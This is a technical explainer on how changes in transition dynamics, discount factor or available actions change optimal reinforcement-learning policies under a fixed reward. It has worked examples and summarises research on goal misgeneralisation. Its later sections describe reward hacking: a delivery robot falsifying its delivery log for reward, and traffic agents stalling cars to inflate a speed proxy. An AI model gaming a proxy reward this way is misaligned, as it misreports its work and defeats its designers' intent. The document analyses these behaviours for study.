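# How a Change in Dynamics Alters Optimal Behaviour Under a Fixed Reward

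## Rewards, dynamics and optimal policies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (such as a robot or a game-playing program) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s and which economists and ecologists also use to model sequential decisions under uncertainty. It defines the reward separately from the consequences of the agent's actions (the dynamics). The best behaviour depends on both, so a change in the dynamics can change the best behaviour even if the reward stays the same. This matters to anyone who trains an agent in one setting and uses it in another.

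### The parts of a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions for each state. At each time step, the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a next state. The transition kernel, or dynamics, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the next state is s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

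Suppose an operator, the agent, runs a machine that is either working or broken. When it is working, the operator can run it for a shift either fast, for a reward of 10, or slowly, for a reward of 8. Running it fast breaks it with probability p, while running it slowly never breaks it. When it is broken, the only action is repair, which takes a whole shift, earns nothing and always succeeds.

A policy is a rule saying which action to take in each state. To compare policies, we add up their rewards over time, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. The value of a policy in a state is the expected total of discounted rewards from there on. Running slowly for ever is worth 8 + 7.2 + 6.48 and so on, which sums to 80. Running fast whenever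 possible is worth 10 / [(1 − γ)(1 + pγ)], or about 92 if p is 0.1 and about 69 if p is 0.5. An optimal policy is one with the highest value, so even though the rewards are identical in the two cases, the operator should run the machine fast when p is 0.1 and slowly when p is 0.5.

In a larger problem nobody can list and compare all the policies. The theory picks out the best ones through the Bellman optimality equation:

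V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ], where the sum runs over next states s′

In words, the best achievable value in a state is the largest total, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the best achievable values in the states that may follow. Batra (2026) explains in *From Optimal Actions to World Models* that only one set of values satisfies this equation in a finite problem, and that a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses a maximising action in every state. A change in dynamics can change which policy is optimal because the quantity being maximised depends on the transition kernel as well as the reward.

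The advantage of an action is the gain from taking it once and then following a given policy, compared with following that policy from the start. For an operator who always runs the machine fast, a single slow shift has an advantage of about −1.2 when p is 0.1 and about +1.1 when p is 0.5. A policy is optimal when no action in any state has a positive advantage over it, so always running fast stops being optimal when the advantage of a slow shift becomes positive.

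### Three forms of reward

A reward function can be defined on states, state-action pairs, or transitions between states. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) allows all three and excludes only rewards that depend on earlier history. The workshop's rewards of 10 and 8 are defined on state-action pairs. A reward on states might instead give 8 for every shift that begins with the machine in working order, whatever its speed. Slow running would then be optimal for any p above zero.

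The choice between defining a reward on transitions and defining it on state-action pairs matters when the dynamics change. Suppose the owner rewards transitions, paying 11 for a fast shift that leaves the machine working and 1 for a fast shift that ends in a breakdown. With a breakdown probability p of 0.1, the average is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10, as before, and the operator has no reason to behave differently. If p rises to 0.5, the average falls to 6, even though the pay scheme is the same. As Batra states, a reward on transitions becomes a reward on state-action pairs only after averaging over the kernel, so one transition reward can induce different state-action rewards under different kernels.

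The choice between the two payment schemes can decide which policy is optimal. Under the flat payment of 10, fast running beats slow running whenever pγ is below 1/4. An impatient operator with γ at 0.4 therefore keeps running fast even when p is 0.5, since pγ is then 0.2. Under the transition scheme, the same operator should slow down, because a fast shift now averages 6 and risks a lost shift, while a slow shift pays a guaranteed 8. Two analysts could therefore both hold the reward fixed and reach opposite conclusions, if one used the flat payment and the other used the transition scheme.

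A common textbook convention makes it easy to hold the wrong quantity fixed when the dynamics change. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines the reward for a state-action pair as the mean reward under the distribution that the dynamics induce, so r(s, a) already depends on the old dynamics. "The same reward" should therefore mean the same table of numbers in the most detailed form in which the reward accrues. If the reward depends on the next state, the table over transitions stays fixed, and the analyst has to recompute r(s, a) under the new kernel.

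The form of the reward also limits how much a change in dynamics can matter. Batra gives two kernels, each with two states and two actions, *a* and *b*. Under both, *b* is more likely than *a* to lead to state 1, but by different margins. The margins in the two states are 0.4 and 0.2 under one kernel, and 0.1 and 0.3 under the other. If rewards depend only on the state, the agent should choose *b* when state 1 has the higher reward and *a* when it has the lower, whatever the margins, so switching kernels never changes the optimal actions. If rewards can also depend on the action, *b* may carry a penalty, and the size of the margin then determines whether *b* is still worth choosing.

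### What counts as a change in dynamics

The clearest case is a change in the transition probabilities. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, give the example of a robot working outdoors in winter, where each degree of slipperiness corresponds to a different transition function. They report that a small change in the dynamics usually changes the optimal policy slightly, but sometimes makes it jump. In the workshop, with γ at 0.9, the optimal speed jumps as p passes 0.28.

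Adding an action requires new rows in the transition kernel. If rewards depend on actions or transitions, it also requires new entries in the reward table, and "the same reward" has no meaning for that action until they are filled in. A reward that depends only on states needs no new entries, provided the action leads only to existing states. Removing an action doesn't require new entries either, but a state that loses its best action is worth less, which may change the optimal choice several steps earlier.

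A new body or tool tends to combine these cases. Familiar commands have different results, and states that were out of reach come within it. Interference by others belongs here too. From the agent's side other people and other agents are part of the environment, so a colleague who starts switching the machine off at noon has changed the kernel just as surely as worn bearings would. (If the others keep adapting to the agent, no fixed kernel exists, and a single Markov decision process is no longer an adequate model.)

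Changing the discount factor has effects similar to changing the dynamics. Discounting by γ gives the same values as leaving rewards undiscounted in a process that has a probability 1 − γ of ending for good after each step. In the workshop with flat payments, the best speed depends on p and γ only through their product, so halving γ has the same effect on it as halving the risk of breakdown. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) recounts the classical result that, in finite problems, the range of discount factors splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

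*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers language models trained to reason in text, with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Without discounting, a long correct response earns as much as a short one. With a discount factor just below 1, the optimal policies have the shortest average response among policies with the highest attainable accuracy. An observer who saw only the shorter responses might suspect a change in the task. It makes sense to check the discount factor first, because the designer chose it, whereas the kernel is mostly a fact about the world.

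### Behaviour and outcome, true reward and proxy reward

Behaviour is the actions an agent takes, and outcomes are the states that result. An operator who always runs the machine fast will find it broken in one shift out of eleven when p is 0.1 and in one out of three when p is 0.5, so the same behaviour leads to a much worse outcome. If the operator slows down instead, the behaviour changes and the machine never breaks. A change in the optimal policy therefore need not mean worse outcomes, and outcomes can worsen even when the agent behaves exactly as before.

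Which of them should stay constant depends on what the designer cares about. The true reward expresses what the designer cares about in numbers, and the proxy reward is the imperfect stand-in that the agent optimises. Abel and colleagues make a similar distinction with a story about a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learner, Bob, only through a reward function. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking as an agent performing well on the proxy reward and poorly on the true one. It also cites a formal condition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a proxy is hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward.

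How two policies rank depends on the kernel, so an error in the reward can be harmless under some dynamics and harmful under others. Suppose each repair costs the workshop's owner 12, but the operator's pay, again a flat 10 or 8 a shift, doesn't include this cost. With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

| Chance of breakdown (p) | Running fast, proxy reward | Running fast, true reward | Running slowly, either reward |
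|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.7 | 81.8 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 84.7 | 66.4 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 69.0 | 31.7 | 80 |

The omission does no damage at 0.1, where fast running is best under both rewards, or at 0.5, where slow running is. It does damage at 0.2, where running fast still maximises the operator's pay but leaves the owner worse off than running slowly. Between 0.1 and 0.2, the optimal policy under the true reward changes from fast to slow, while the optimal policy under the proxy reward stays the same. A test that checked only for changes in the operator's best policy would therefore have missed the problem.

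### When a trained policy fails to adapt

The operator in these examples always acts optimally for the current reward and dynamics, but a trained agent may not. Its policy can go wrong in situations that training didn't cover, even when the optimal policy is exactly what the designer wants.

The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin earns a reward of 10 and everything else earns nothing. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it in all 114 trials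 in which it got that far, which suggests that it had learnt to move right rather than to reach the wall.

The reward was correctly specified, and the optimal policy was to fetch the coin in both the old and new levels. Langosco and colleagues call the agent's failure goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. It also differs from exploiting a misspecified reward, which earns a high score on that reward. The CoinRun agent scored poorly on the reward it was trained on. Goal misgeneralisation and a misspecified reward can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, so a poor score does not rule out a misspecified reward.

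A low score can also mean that little reward is available in the new setting. The better measure is regret, the shortfall against an optimal policy in the same setting. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) base their account on regret in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They treat each layout of a game as a "level" with its own starting states and transitions. The true goal and a "proxy goal" (here a goal that nobody wrote down, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually lies) call for the same behaviour in some levels and different behaviour in others. Because training never reaches the optimum exactly, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can still count as approximately optimal if the levels that separate the two goals are rarer in training than the margin of error, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

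This fits the CoinRun results, where placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have an adversary choose the training levels where regret is highest. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible cannot misgeneralise badly in any mixture of the available levels. Current training methods only approximate this ideal, and in their grid worlds these methods did better than ordinary training but still sometimes failed. The proof also assumes that levels that would reveal misgeneralisation are available before deployment and that the reward is correct in them. These are strong assumptions when nobody foresaw the change in dynamics.

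Predicting which goal an agent will learn remains hard. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 unfamiliar environments. A single score for each object predicted the direction of about 90% of held-out preferences. Shape generally counted for more than colour. Yet an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line went to a yellow gem rather than a red line 89% of the time, so this bias does not carry over from one set-up to another. Brown and Young also found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal. These were small agents in toy mazes, but predicting what they would do in a new environment still required knowing their earlier training as well as their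 latest reward.

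## How to tell whether a change in dynamics alters the optimal policy

A delivery robot has to get a parcel across a river. It earns +1 for logging a delivery and −1 for falling into the water, and either event ends the task. (Rewarding the log entry rather than the parcel's arrival makes no difference as long as the robot can't log a delivery it hasn't made.) The robot can take a bridge, which needs one step but drops it into the water with probability p, or a safe road, which needs three steps. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and a reward on the first step is not discounted.

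The bridge is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. The road gives a reward of 1 on the third step, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. The bridge is therefore the better route when p is below 0.095.

| Chance of falling (p) | Bridge | Road | Optimal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.81 | Bridge |
| 0.095 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Either |
| 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.81 | Road |

Comparing every policy is easy when there are only two routes. But a problem with 50 states and two actions in each has more than 10^15 policies, so an analyst needs a test that doesn't require listing them all.

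### Testing the old policy under the new dynamics

The exact test needs the old optimal policy π, the reward table and the new kernel. If rewards depend on the next state, the analyst first recomputes the average reward r(s, a) under the new kernel. The next step is to find what π is now worth in every state, by solving one linear equation per state:

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)

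These values give the advantage of every action in every state:

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − V(s)

The old policy π is still optimal exactly when no advantage is positive, because its values then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation.

Suppose the old policy is to take the bridge, and p rises to 0.15. The policy is now worth 0.70 at the start. Setting out on the road instead is worth 0.81, so its advantage is +0.11 and the old policy is no longer optimal. At p = 0.05, that advantage was −0.09.

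The analyst has to check every state, including those the old policy never visits. Suppose the robot can turn back after its first step on the road, and its old policy is to do so, since a robot that always took the bridge in training may have learnt any behaviour on the road. When p is 0.15, setting out on the road, turning back and then crossing the bridge is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.57, which is less than the 0.70 from crossing the bridge directly. An analyst who checked only the start would therefore accept the old policy. They would find the error by checking the state after the first step on the road, where continuing is worth 0.90 and turning back only 0.63.

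Switching to an action with a positive advantage always improves the policy, and repeating the test and the switch eventually leads to the new optimum. The improvement can be small, however. At p = 0.10 the road is optimal, but staying on the bridge lowers the value by only 0.01. The outcomes differ much more than the values do, because one robot in ten falls off the bridge and none falls on the road.

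### The set of rewards that make a policy optimal

The same test can run in the other direction, by holding the policy fixed and asking which rewards make it optimal. The answer is simplest when the reward depends only on the current state. Every action in a state then earns the same immediate reward, which cancels out, and only the values of the next states matter. A policy π is optimal exactly when

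(P(s, π(s)) − P(s, a)) · (I − γP^π)⁻¹ · r ≥ 0 for every state s and action a

Here P(s, a) is the row of next-state probabilities for action a in state s, P^π is the matrix of the rows that π uses, I is the identity matrix and r is the list of state rewards. The product (I − γP^π)⁻¹ · r is the list of state values under π. Each inequality therefore requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high under the chosen action as under any other action.

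Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised this set of rewards to infer rewards from observed behaviour. They stressed that the set is large. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, for which every policy is optimal.

The kernel appears twice in the inequality, so the set of rewards that satisfy it changes with the kernel, even though the actual reward stays fixed. In the robot's case, let d > 0 be the reward for a delivery and c the penalty for a fall. (Giving these for being in the final state delays both routes' rewards by one step, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The bridge is optimal when (1 − p)d − pc ≥ 0.81d, or c ≤ d(0.19 − p)/p. The penalty can therefore be as large as 2.8d when p = 0.05, but only about 0.27d when p = 0.15. The actual reward, with c and d both equal to 1, is in the set at p = 0.05 but not at p = 0.15. Once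 p exceeds 0.19, the bridge isn't optimal even if there is no penalty for falling.

### A margin test for small changes

The exact test requires the new kernel, but sometimes an analyst knows only that it is close to the old one. Let e be the largest change in any row, where a row's change is the sum of the absolute changes in its next-state probabilities. If p rises from 0.05 to 0.06, for example, one outcome gains 0.01 and the other loses 0.01, so e is 0.02.

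A classical result, the simulation lemma, limits how far the value of a fixed policy can move. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the standard argument. Suppose that the rewards r(s, a) lie between 0 and 1 and don't change. No state is then worth less than 0 or more than 1/(1 − γ). The change in a single row moves at most e/2 of the probability from better next states to worse ones, which costs at most γe/(2(1 − γ)). The same loss can recur at every later step, and adding up the discounted losses multiplies the figure by 1/(1 − γ). The value of the policy therefore moves by at most

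B = γe / (2(1 − γ)²)

The optimal value also changes by at most B, because no policy's value changes by more than that. An action's value, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, can change by up to γe/(2(1 − γ)) through its own row and up to γB through the values of later states, which add up to B. In the worst case, the best action loses B and the second-best gains B, so the old policy is still optimal if the action gap is more than 2B in every state.

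If the reward depends on the next state, changing the kernel also changes r(s, a). *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) bounds this extra change, and *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) includes a separate term for it in its version of the lemma. For transition rewards between 0 and 1, r(s, a) changes by at most e/2, and the limit rises to e/(2(1 − γ)²).

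The delivery robot example shows how conservative this test is. The robot's rewards span 2 rather than 1, so the limit doubles to 100e. If p changes by δ, then e is 2δ, so each action value moves by at most 200δ and the gap between two actions shrinks by at most 400δ. At p = 0.05 the action gap is 0.09, so the test guarantees that the bridge stays optimal only if 400δ is less than 0.09, which allows p to rise to about 0.0502. In fact the bridge stays optimal up to p = 0.095, an increase 200 times as large.

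The standard bound is loose partly because its argument counts the same error again at every step. Lobel and Parr point out that the total soon exceeds a probability of 1. They instead track how much the old and new distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − e/2 of the overlap remains after each step, which gives a bound of 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2)) on the change in value when rewards don't change. With γ at 0.9 and e at 0.4, the old bound is 18, although no value can exceed 10, while the new one is 6.4. They also prove that the new bound can't be improved in general. Their worst case is a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step under the old kernel. Under the new kernel, the agent has a probability of e/2 at each step of moving from that state to one with a value of zero.

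This improvement doesn't help in the robot's case, because the two limits are almost identical when e is tiny. The robot crosses the bridge only once, so its loss can't recur, but both limits allow for a loss at every step. The margin test also assumes the change hurts the best action and helps its closest rival. A change that lowers the value of both actions equally doesn't change their order.

Passing the margin test guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, but failing it is not evidence that the policy changes. When the test fails, the lemma still bounds the loss from keeping a policy that was optimal under the old kernel. Lobel and Parr show that such a policy falls short of the new optimum by at most twice the bound on the value error.

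### Changes that never matter, whatever the reward

Some changes in dynamics leave the optimal actions unchanged for every possible reward. Batra identifies exactly which changes do this for each form of reward, holding the states, actions and discount factor fixed.

For rewards on state-action pairs, an old kernel P and a new kernel Q always give the same optimal actions if and only if a single invertible matrix L, whose rows each sum to 1, satisfies

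Q(s, a) = (P(s, a) + (1/γ) · e_s · (L − I)) · L⁻¹ for every state s and action a

where e_s is a row with 1 in position s and 0 elsewhere. The matrix converts old values into new ones, and the same matrix works for every policy and every reward. The proof uses rewards that make all actions equally good under P. If Q always gives the same optimal actions, they must be equally good under Q as well, and that is possible only if one matrix links the values of all policies. It follows that every advantage is the same under both kernels. Two kernels that always agree on which action is best must therefore also agree on how much better it is.

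To apply the condition, an analyst can pick any policy π, compute L = (I − γQ^π)⁻¹(I − γP^π), and check the formula for each state and action. If there are n states with m actions each, a kernel has mn(n − 1) free parameters. Around a kernel with no zero probabilities, the changes that pass form a family with only n(n − 1) dimensions, so a change picked at random will almost certainly alter the optimal actions for some reward.

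The table below gives the probability that the next state is 1 under three kernels, each with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, *a* and *b*. The first two columns are the kernels from Batra's example. The third comes from applying the formula to the first kernel with γ = 0.9, and its values are rounded.

| State and action | Kernel P | Kernel Q | "Sticky" kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0, action *a* | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
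| State 0, action *b* | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| State 1, action *a* | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| State 1, action *b* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

Under the sticky kernel, the choice between *a* and *b* has half as much effect on the next state as under P. But the agent also tends to stay where it is, which doubles the difference in value between the two states. These effects cancel exactly only when the discount factor is 0.9. At that discount factor, P and the sticky kernel have the same optimal policies for every state-action reward.

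P and Q are a weaker match. They always have the same optimal policy when the reward depends only on the state. Batra proves this by showing that, under both kernels, state 1 has the higher value exactly when it has the higher reward. They don't always agree for state-action rewards, because the formula requires the effects of the choice in both states to change by the same factor, and going from Q to P multiplies the effect by 4 in state 0 and by 2/3 in state 1.

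A small penalty for using *b* is enough to reveal the difference. Suppose the reward is 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 0, each use of *b* subtracts 0.2, and γ is still 0.9. Under P, *b* adds 0.34 of future value in state 0 and 0.17 in state 1, so the agent should use it only in state 0. The figures are the same under the sticky kernel. Under Q, *b* adds 0.08 in state 0 and 0.24 in state 1, so the agent should use it only in state 1.

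When rewards can depend on the transition, the two kernels must satisfy the matrix condition and also have identical rows in every state with more than one action. If two rows differ, some reward that depends on the next state averages zero under one but not the other. For example, a reward of 4 when *a* leads from state 0 to state 1, and −1 when it leads back to state 0, averages zero under P but about −0.64 under the sticky kernel. With no other rewards, every action is optimal under P, but *a* is suboptimal in state 0 under the sticky kernel. Rows can differ only in a state with a single action, and only if rewarding visits to that state would never make one action better than another in any state.

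These theorems set a much stricter standard than most analysts need. If p rises from 0.05 to 0.09, the bridge's row changes in a state where the robot has a choice, so some transition reward must lead to a different optimal policy. One such reward penalizes a fall by 2 instead of 1, which lowers the bridge's value from 0.85 to 0.73 and makes the road better. With the robot's actual reward, the bridge remains optimal. Requiring optimal actions to stay the same *for every reward* makes sense for someone building a simulator in which others will train agents on rewards not yet written. Someone with only one reward needs only the advantage test. Batra also leaves open what follows when two kernels agree only approximately, or on only a limited set of rewards.

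### Changing the discount factor

Changing the discount factor γ can also change the optimal route while the reward and the kernel stay fixed. The bridge gives its reward on the first step, so its value is 1 − 2p at any discount factor, while the road's value is γ². At p = 0.05, the road is better once γ exceeds √0.9, or about 0.949. At p = 0.15, the threshold is about 0.837. A designer who raised γ from 0.9 to 0.95 at p = 0.05 would move the robot from the bridge to the road without any change in the bridge. A designer who lowered γ to 0.8 at p = 0.15 would put the robot back on the bridge, which would hide the effect of the greater danger.

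*Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* (Smallwood, 1966) gives a procedure for finding the discount factor γ at which two policies are equally good, and extends it to map the optimal policy over any range of γ. *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems* (Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg, 1985) does the same with linear programming. Its method starts from the policy with the highest immediate rewards, which is optimal when γ is close to zero, and finds how far γ can rise before another policy becomes optimal.

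As the discount factor γ varies, the optimal policy in a finite problem switches only finitely many times, because the value of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023, *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*). The difference between two policies' values is then also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Turner (2022) shows in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in a problem with n states and rewards that depend only on the state, the order of two policies' values can reverse at most 2n − 1 times.

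Turner also identifies when such switches, or "optimal policy shifts", can happen. Under deterministic dynamics, a shift requires a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. A reward for reaching a single state therefore never produces a shift in a deterministic world, because the shortest route is best at every discount factor. Random transitions make a shift possible, since a quicker route may be less likely to succeed. The robot example fits this pattern, because the bridge is best for every γ below 1 when p is 0.

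Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that each finite problem has a threshold below 1 such that any policy optimal for some discount factor γ above it is also optimal for all higher values. For the robot, the threshold is 0.949 at p = 0.05. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* shows that discounting shortens a language model's responses without reducing accuracy, but this result holds only above such a threshold. Below it, the optimal policy may finish sooner but have a lower chance of success. Because these thresholds depend on the kernel, a discount factor that was above the threshold before a change in dynamics may be below it afterwards.

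### When the dynamics are only estimated

The new kernel is usually estimated from data, so it helps to check whether the uncertainty extends across a point where the optimal policy changes. If the robot has fallen 5 times in 100 crossings of the altered bridge, a 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.02 to 0.11. This includes the threshold of 0.095, so the data don't show which route is best. With 20 falls in 400 crossings, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.08, and the bridge is better for every value in that range. When many probabilities are uncertain, the analyst can draw a large number of kernels that fit the data and run the advantage test on each.

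Data collected under the old policy may not show a change that alters the optimal policy. For example, if a robot always takes the bridge, its data won't show that the alternative road has become shorter.

If the data can't settle the question, the designer has to decide how to treat the uncertainty. Robust reinforcement learning defines a set of plausible kernels and picks the policy with the best worst case:

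max over π of [ min over plausible P of the value of π under P ]

If p lies between 0.02 and 0.11, the bridge is worth 0.78 in the worst case, so a robust robot takes the road. A robot that maximises the average value, with 0.05 as its best estimate of p, takes the bridge, which has an average value of 0.90. Nikulski and colleagues favour averaging over the plausible kernels. They consider the worst-case approach too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. If a fall would destroy an expensive robot, the designer might well prefer the pessimistic choice, but a larger penalty for falling would express that preference more directly.

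Another approach is to train one agent to produce a suitable policy for any kernel in a family. Ingebrand and colleagues represent each transition function as a weighted sum of learned basis functions. They estimate the weights from a sample of transitions and feed them to the policy as an extra input. The agent needs no further training in a new setting, but it needs data from that setting before it can act well. Ingebrand and colleagues assume that such data are available and leave open how to collect them.

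Nikulski and colleagues let both the reward and the dynamics change. They build on successor features, which are the discounted totals of the features an agent can expect to encounter under a given policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, multiplying the totals by the weights gives the policy's value, so evaluating the policy under a new reward requires only new weights. This normally works only if the dynamics stay the same. Robust successor features add a second set of weights that describes the dynamics, so the agent can estimate action values for a new combination of reward and dynamics without retraining.

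The researchers tested the method on a grid of three rows and four columns, where one exit gave a reward of +1, another gave −1, and each step carried a small penalty. The agent moved in its intended direction with a probability between 0.65 and 0.95, and otherwise slipped sideways. As with the bridge and the road, reliable movement favours a short path past the bad exit, and slippery movement favours a detour. The researchers trained the agent on four combinations of reliability and step penalty, then tested it on closely spaced combinations across the whole range.

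| Method | States with the optimal action | Average error in action values |
|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 93.6% | 0.063 |
| Trained with varying dynamics only | 91.3% | 0.263 |
| Trained with varying rewards only | 86.8% | 0.186 |
| Earlier method without a description of the kernel | 86.7% | 0.131 |

The version trained only with varying dynamics had the largest value errors but the second-best policies. Large errors don't change the policy if they preserve the order of the actions, which is also why the margin test is so conservative. The comparison suggests that an agent facing new dynamics benefits more from experience of varied dynamics than from values that are accurate on average.

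The test was easy in some respects, since the grid is tiny, the researchers supplied the features, and the agent received the true weights for each new combination. Even so, the agent chose a wrong action in about one state in sixteen, and a single error at a fork can send it down the wrong route. The theoretical guarantee also weakens if any of the reference tasks the agent uses has very different dynamics from the new task, because any of them can determine the chosen action. For now, a policy predicted this way is best treated as a candidate. An analyst with a reasonable estimate of the new kernel can check it with the advantage test, just as they would check the old policy.

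## When new abilities make an imperfect reward fail

The advantage test shows whether the optimal policy changes, but not whether the new policy is what the designer wants. Suppose the bridge ices over and the delivery robot's chance of falling, p, rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The robot switches to the road, as its designer would want. Now suppose instead that the bridge stays as it was, but a software update lets the robot write to the delivery log. It can log a delivery without leaving the depot, which earns the reward of 1 on the first step and ends the task, though the customer receives nothing. The bridge is worth 1 − 2p and the road 0.81, so a false entry earns more than either whenever p is above zero.

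### Telling adaptation from harm

The analyst has to score the new policy on the true reward to tell these cases apart. Here the true reward is +1 for a parcel that arrives and −1 for a fall, and the proxy matched it until the update.

| Situation | Optimal choice under the proxy | Its proxy value | Its true value | Best available true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change (p = 0.05) | Bridge | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
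| Ice (p = 0.15) | Road | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Log access (p = 0.05) | False entry | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |

The difference between the last two columns is the robot's regret on the true reward, which is zero on the ice and 0.90 after the update.

A different comparison, between switching and staying on the bridge, shows whether the switch itself did harm. Switching gained 0.11 on the ice and lost 0.90 after the update. An agent can also have high regret without switching, like the workshop operator who kept running the machine fast at p = 0.2.

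### Adding an action

The false entry illustrates a general result. If an agent gains new actions while its old actions keep their consequences and rewards, the best achievable proxy reward can't fall in any of the old states.

Every old policy is still available after new actions are added, because the agent can ignore them. If it does, it reaches the same states with the same probabilities and earns the same rewards, so each old policy keeps its value. The new maximum value is taken over all the old policies and some extra ones, so it is at least as high as the old maximum.

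The same argument holds for the best achievable true reward, but not for the true reward of the proxy-optimal policy, because the agent chooses that policy for its proxy reward. A safe ferry that takes two steps would be worth 0.90 under both rewards, so on the icy day it would raise both values from 0.81 to 0.90. Write access raises the proxy value from 0.90 to 1 and cuts the true value from 0.90 to 0.

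The possible loss depends on how badly the proxy misjudges the available policies. Write J for the value of a policy at the start, and let ε be the largest difference between any policy's proxy value and its true value. If π̂ is the best policy under the proxy and π* is the best under the true reward, then

J_true(π̂) ≥ J_proxy(π̂) − ε ≥ J_proxy(π*) − ε ≥ J_true(π*) − 2ε

so the loss is at most 2ε. Before the update, ε was zero. The false entry raises it to 1. Years of good results with the old policies would have given the designer no warning, because ε now covers policies that the robot couldn't follow before. (A penalty for false entries helps only if someone can detect them.)

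Extra information, such as readings from a new sensor, is like extra actions in that it can't lower the best achievable proxy reward, because the agent can ignore it. However, these results concern optimal policies. An agent that learns by trial and error may do worse with more actions, because it has more to try. People may also react to the agent's new abilities in ways that change the consequences of its old actions.

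### Experiments with nine imperfect rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported an early systematic experiment in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings, then scored them on the true reward. In their main test, they increased the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
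|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic policy | Gives health too little weight | No |
| Epidemic policy | Omits political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
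| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of the game's score | No |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk instead of cost to the patient | Yes, but not suddenly |

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a motorway from a slip road. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learnt to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The cars already on the motorway, which greatly outnumbered the joining cars, no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer, because the passengers on the slip road were stuck.

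A larger network doesn't change the dynamics. The road, the other drivers and the proxy reward were the same for every network, so the optimal policy was too. If stopping on the slip road scores higher than merging, it always did, and the small networks failed to discover that strategy. The results on network size therefore show that a weak agent's good behaviour is poor evidence that its reward is sound. An analyst could have found the flaw without a larger network by calculating the reward a stationary car would get.

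Pan and colleagues also ran two smaller tests in which they changed what the agent could do or observe but kept its network the same size. In the traffic setting, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size, then made the steps smaller. Halving a step keeps all the old accelerations and adds new ones between them, so the argument about added actions applies. The proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.

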